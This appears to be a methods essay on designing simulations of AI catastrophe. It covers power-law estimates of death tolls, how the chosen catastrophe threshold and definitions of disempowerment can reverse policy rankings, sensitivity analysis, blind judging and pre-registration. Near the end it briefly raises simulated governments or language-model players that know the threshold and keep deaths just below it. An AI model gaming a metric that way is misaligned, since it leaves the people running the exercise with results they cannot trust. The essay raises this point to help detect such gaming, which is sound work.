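The exponent *a* determines how quickly deadlier events become rarer. Raising the threshold from 10 million deaths to 820 million, a tenth of the model's population, divides the number of mass-death runs by 82<sup>*a*</sup>. If 90 of 1,000 runs pass the lower threshold, about ten would pass the higher one when *a* is 0.5, and about one when *a* is 1.

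Those two exponents are invented, but researchers have estimated *a* for real events. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports a fit for large wars between states. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) covers many kinds of disaster, including earthquakes, floods and epidemics. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses 72 epidemics since 429 BC. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with individual events within a war.

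The table converts their results to *a*. Most of the results describe how common each exact death toll is instead of how many events exceed it, so converting them means subtracting 1.

| Events | Exponent *a* | Fall in the count from 10 million to 820 million |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters of all kinds | 0.48 | 8-fold |
| Large wars between states | 0.53 | 10-fold |
| Epidemics | 0.62 | 15-fold |
| Separate events within a war | About 1.5 | About 740-fold |

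The last row shows that the exponent depends on what counts as one event. A modeller who treats an AI-driven war as a single event should expect far more deaths at the top of the range than one who treats each attack separately.

These figures are very uncertain. Moving Cirillo and Taleb's estimate by up to one standard error in either direction gives a fall of anywhere from 8-fold to 55-fold, rather than 15-fold. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a power law may fit the data, but that distributions with fewer extreme events could fit equally well.

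The higher threshold, 820 million deaths, is also far beyond most of the evidence. The deadliest war in Clauset and colleagues' data on wars between states is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, about a fiftieth of the threshold. None of these events was an AI disaster. A researcher should therefore measure the exponent that the model itself produces and tell readers how far the results depend on it.

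### When the threshold changes the recommendation

Suppose policy A leaves a 4% chance of mass death at the 10 million threshold and a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment. Policy B leaves a 6% chance of mass death and a 0.2% chance of permanent disempowerment. All four figures are invented. No run has both outcomes, and none ends in collapse.

If only mass death counts, A is better at any threshold, provided that death tolls follow the same power law under both policies. If both outcomes count, the answer depends on the threshold. With *a* = 0.5, the failure rates are:

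| Deaths needed | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5.0% | 6.2% | A |
| 62.5 million | 2.6% | 2.6% | Neither |
| 820 million | 1.4% | 0.9% | B |

Raising the threshold removes most of the mass-death runs, where A has its advantage, but leaves disempowerment unchanged. The policies tie when the number of mass-death runs has fallen by a factor of 2.5. That happens at a threshold of 62.5 million deaths if *a* is 0.5, and 25 million if *a* is 1. Both thresholds lie between two published definitions of catastrophe, so two researchers who each used one of those definitions could recommend opposite policies from the same runs.

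The failure rate also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose instead that permanent disempowerment is *w* times as bad as a mass death at the 10 million threshold. A then scores 4 + *w* and B scores 6 + 0.2*w*, so B is better if *w* is more than 2.5. The value of *w* depends on what people value, so simulation can't determine it.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for the results under several versions of the rule. The European Commission recommends quantifying uncertainty partly because uncertainty can change the ranking of policy options. It also warns that changing one assumption at a time can be inaccurate or insufficient, because assumptions interact.

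Two changes to the rule can together reverse the ranking of A and B even if neither does so alone. Raising the threshold from 10 million to 40 million deaths halves the number of mass-death runs, which brings the total catastrophe rate to 3% for A and 3.2% for B. If shortening the hold period from three turns to one raises A's rate of disempowerment to 1.5% and leaves B's unchanged, the totals at the original threshold are 5.5% for A and 6.2% for B. A has the lower total in both cases, but making both changes gives A 3.5% and B 3.2%. A reviewer who tested the changes only separately would wrongly think that A's lead was secure.

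Testing combinations takes little computation if the program has saved the state variables for every turn. Four death thresholds, three hold periods and three versions of the control clause give 36 rules. The researcher can apply all of them to the same runs and report how often each policy ranks first, although a shorter hold period needs some extra continuations.

The same exercise can identify which choices matter most. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) describes sensitivity analysis as a way to measure the relative importance of a simulator's inputs. In the European Commission's example, a model estimates the cost of a chemical accident at between €2 billion and €20 billion, and the stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variance in that estimate. In a model of AI catastrophe, the researcher could vary the death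 threshold alongside the speed of AI progress and the hazard rate. If the threshold had the largest effect on the gap between A and B, better forecasts of AI progress would do little to help choose between the policies.

Outsiders should help choose the versions. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposes "sensitivity auditing", which extends these checks to models used in policy debates. It recommends looking for rhetorical uses of a model, exploring the whole space of assumptions, and inviting the people concerned to scrutinise the work. Someone who fears a surveillance state would probably suggest different clauses from someone who fears a pandemic.

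The second request is that independent judges classify a sample of runs without knowing which policy produced them. If 5% of runs are catastrophes, a random sample of 60 will contain only about three. A better sample might have 20 clear catastrophes, 20 clear non-catastrophes and 20 runs close to a cut-off.

One group of judges should apply the written rule to the records of each run. If they disagree, the rule's wording is unclear. Another group should read the same records without seeing the rule and decide for themselves whether each run was a catastrophe. If most of them call the handover a catastrophe and the rule doesn't, the rule probably lacks a clause. The first group's judgments couldn't have revealed this problem, because they might all apply a bad rule in the same way.

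The researcher should publish how often the judges agreed, along with the runs they disagreed on, because a reviewer can't rely on the judges' credentials alone. According to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, none of the five US military services had standard education or qualifications for wargamers. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events but notes that scholars have little guidance on how to use them.

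A reviewer should also ask for a check on whether too many runs fall just below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 million deaths. If death tolls follow a power law with *a* = 0.5, about 16% more runs should have between 9 and 10 million deaths than between 10 and 11 million. If the model produces 60 runs in the lower range and 15 in the upper, something is probably wrong. The simulated governments may have access to the threshold and stop just short of it, or a policy may be delaying deaths until they fall outside the five-year window.

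The rule will miss some bad runs even without any such cause, so the search should look for the worst run that still counts as "no catastrophe". If an AI-caused famine kills 1.98 million people a year and ends with turn ten, 19.8 million die in total, but any five turns contain only 9.9 million deaths. The run doesn't count as undetermined either, because the famine has ended. Another run might narrowly miss all three clauses, with 9 million deaths, supplies at 52% and one lost system. The researcher can show such runs to the blind judges and, if they object, change the rule before the main set of runs.

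Finally, the researcher should publish the rule before play begins. Otherwise, someone who prefers policy B could look at the results, choose the 820 million threshold and defend it by pointing to the forecasters who use it. The researcher should also publish the list of recovery measures and the plan for combining the results, since either could change the ranking too. If the researcher later finds a mistake in the rule, they can correct it and report the results under both versions.

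A designer who wants to keep the threshold from the players in a tabletop exercise can give a dated copy of the rule to someone outside the project and publish the rule when play ends. If language models are the players, the designer should also keep the threshold out of their prompts, unless the people they represent would know it.
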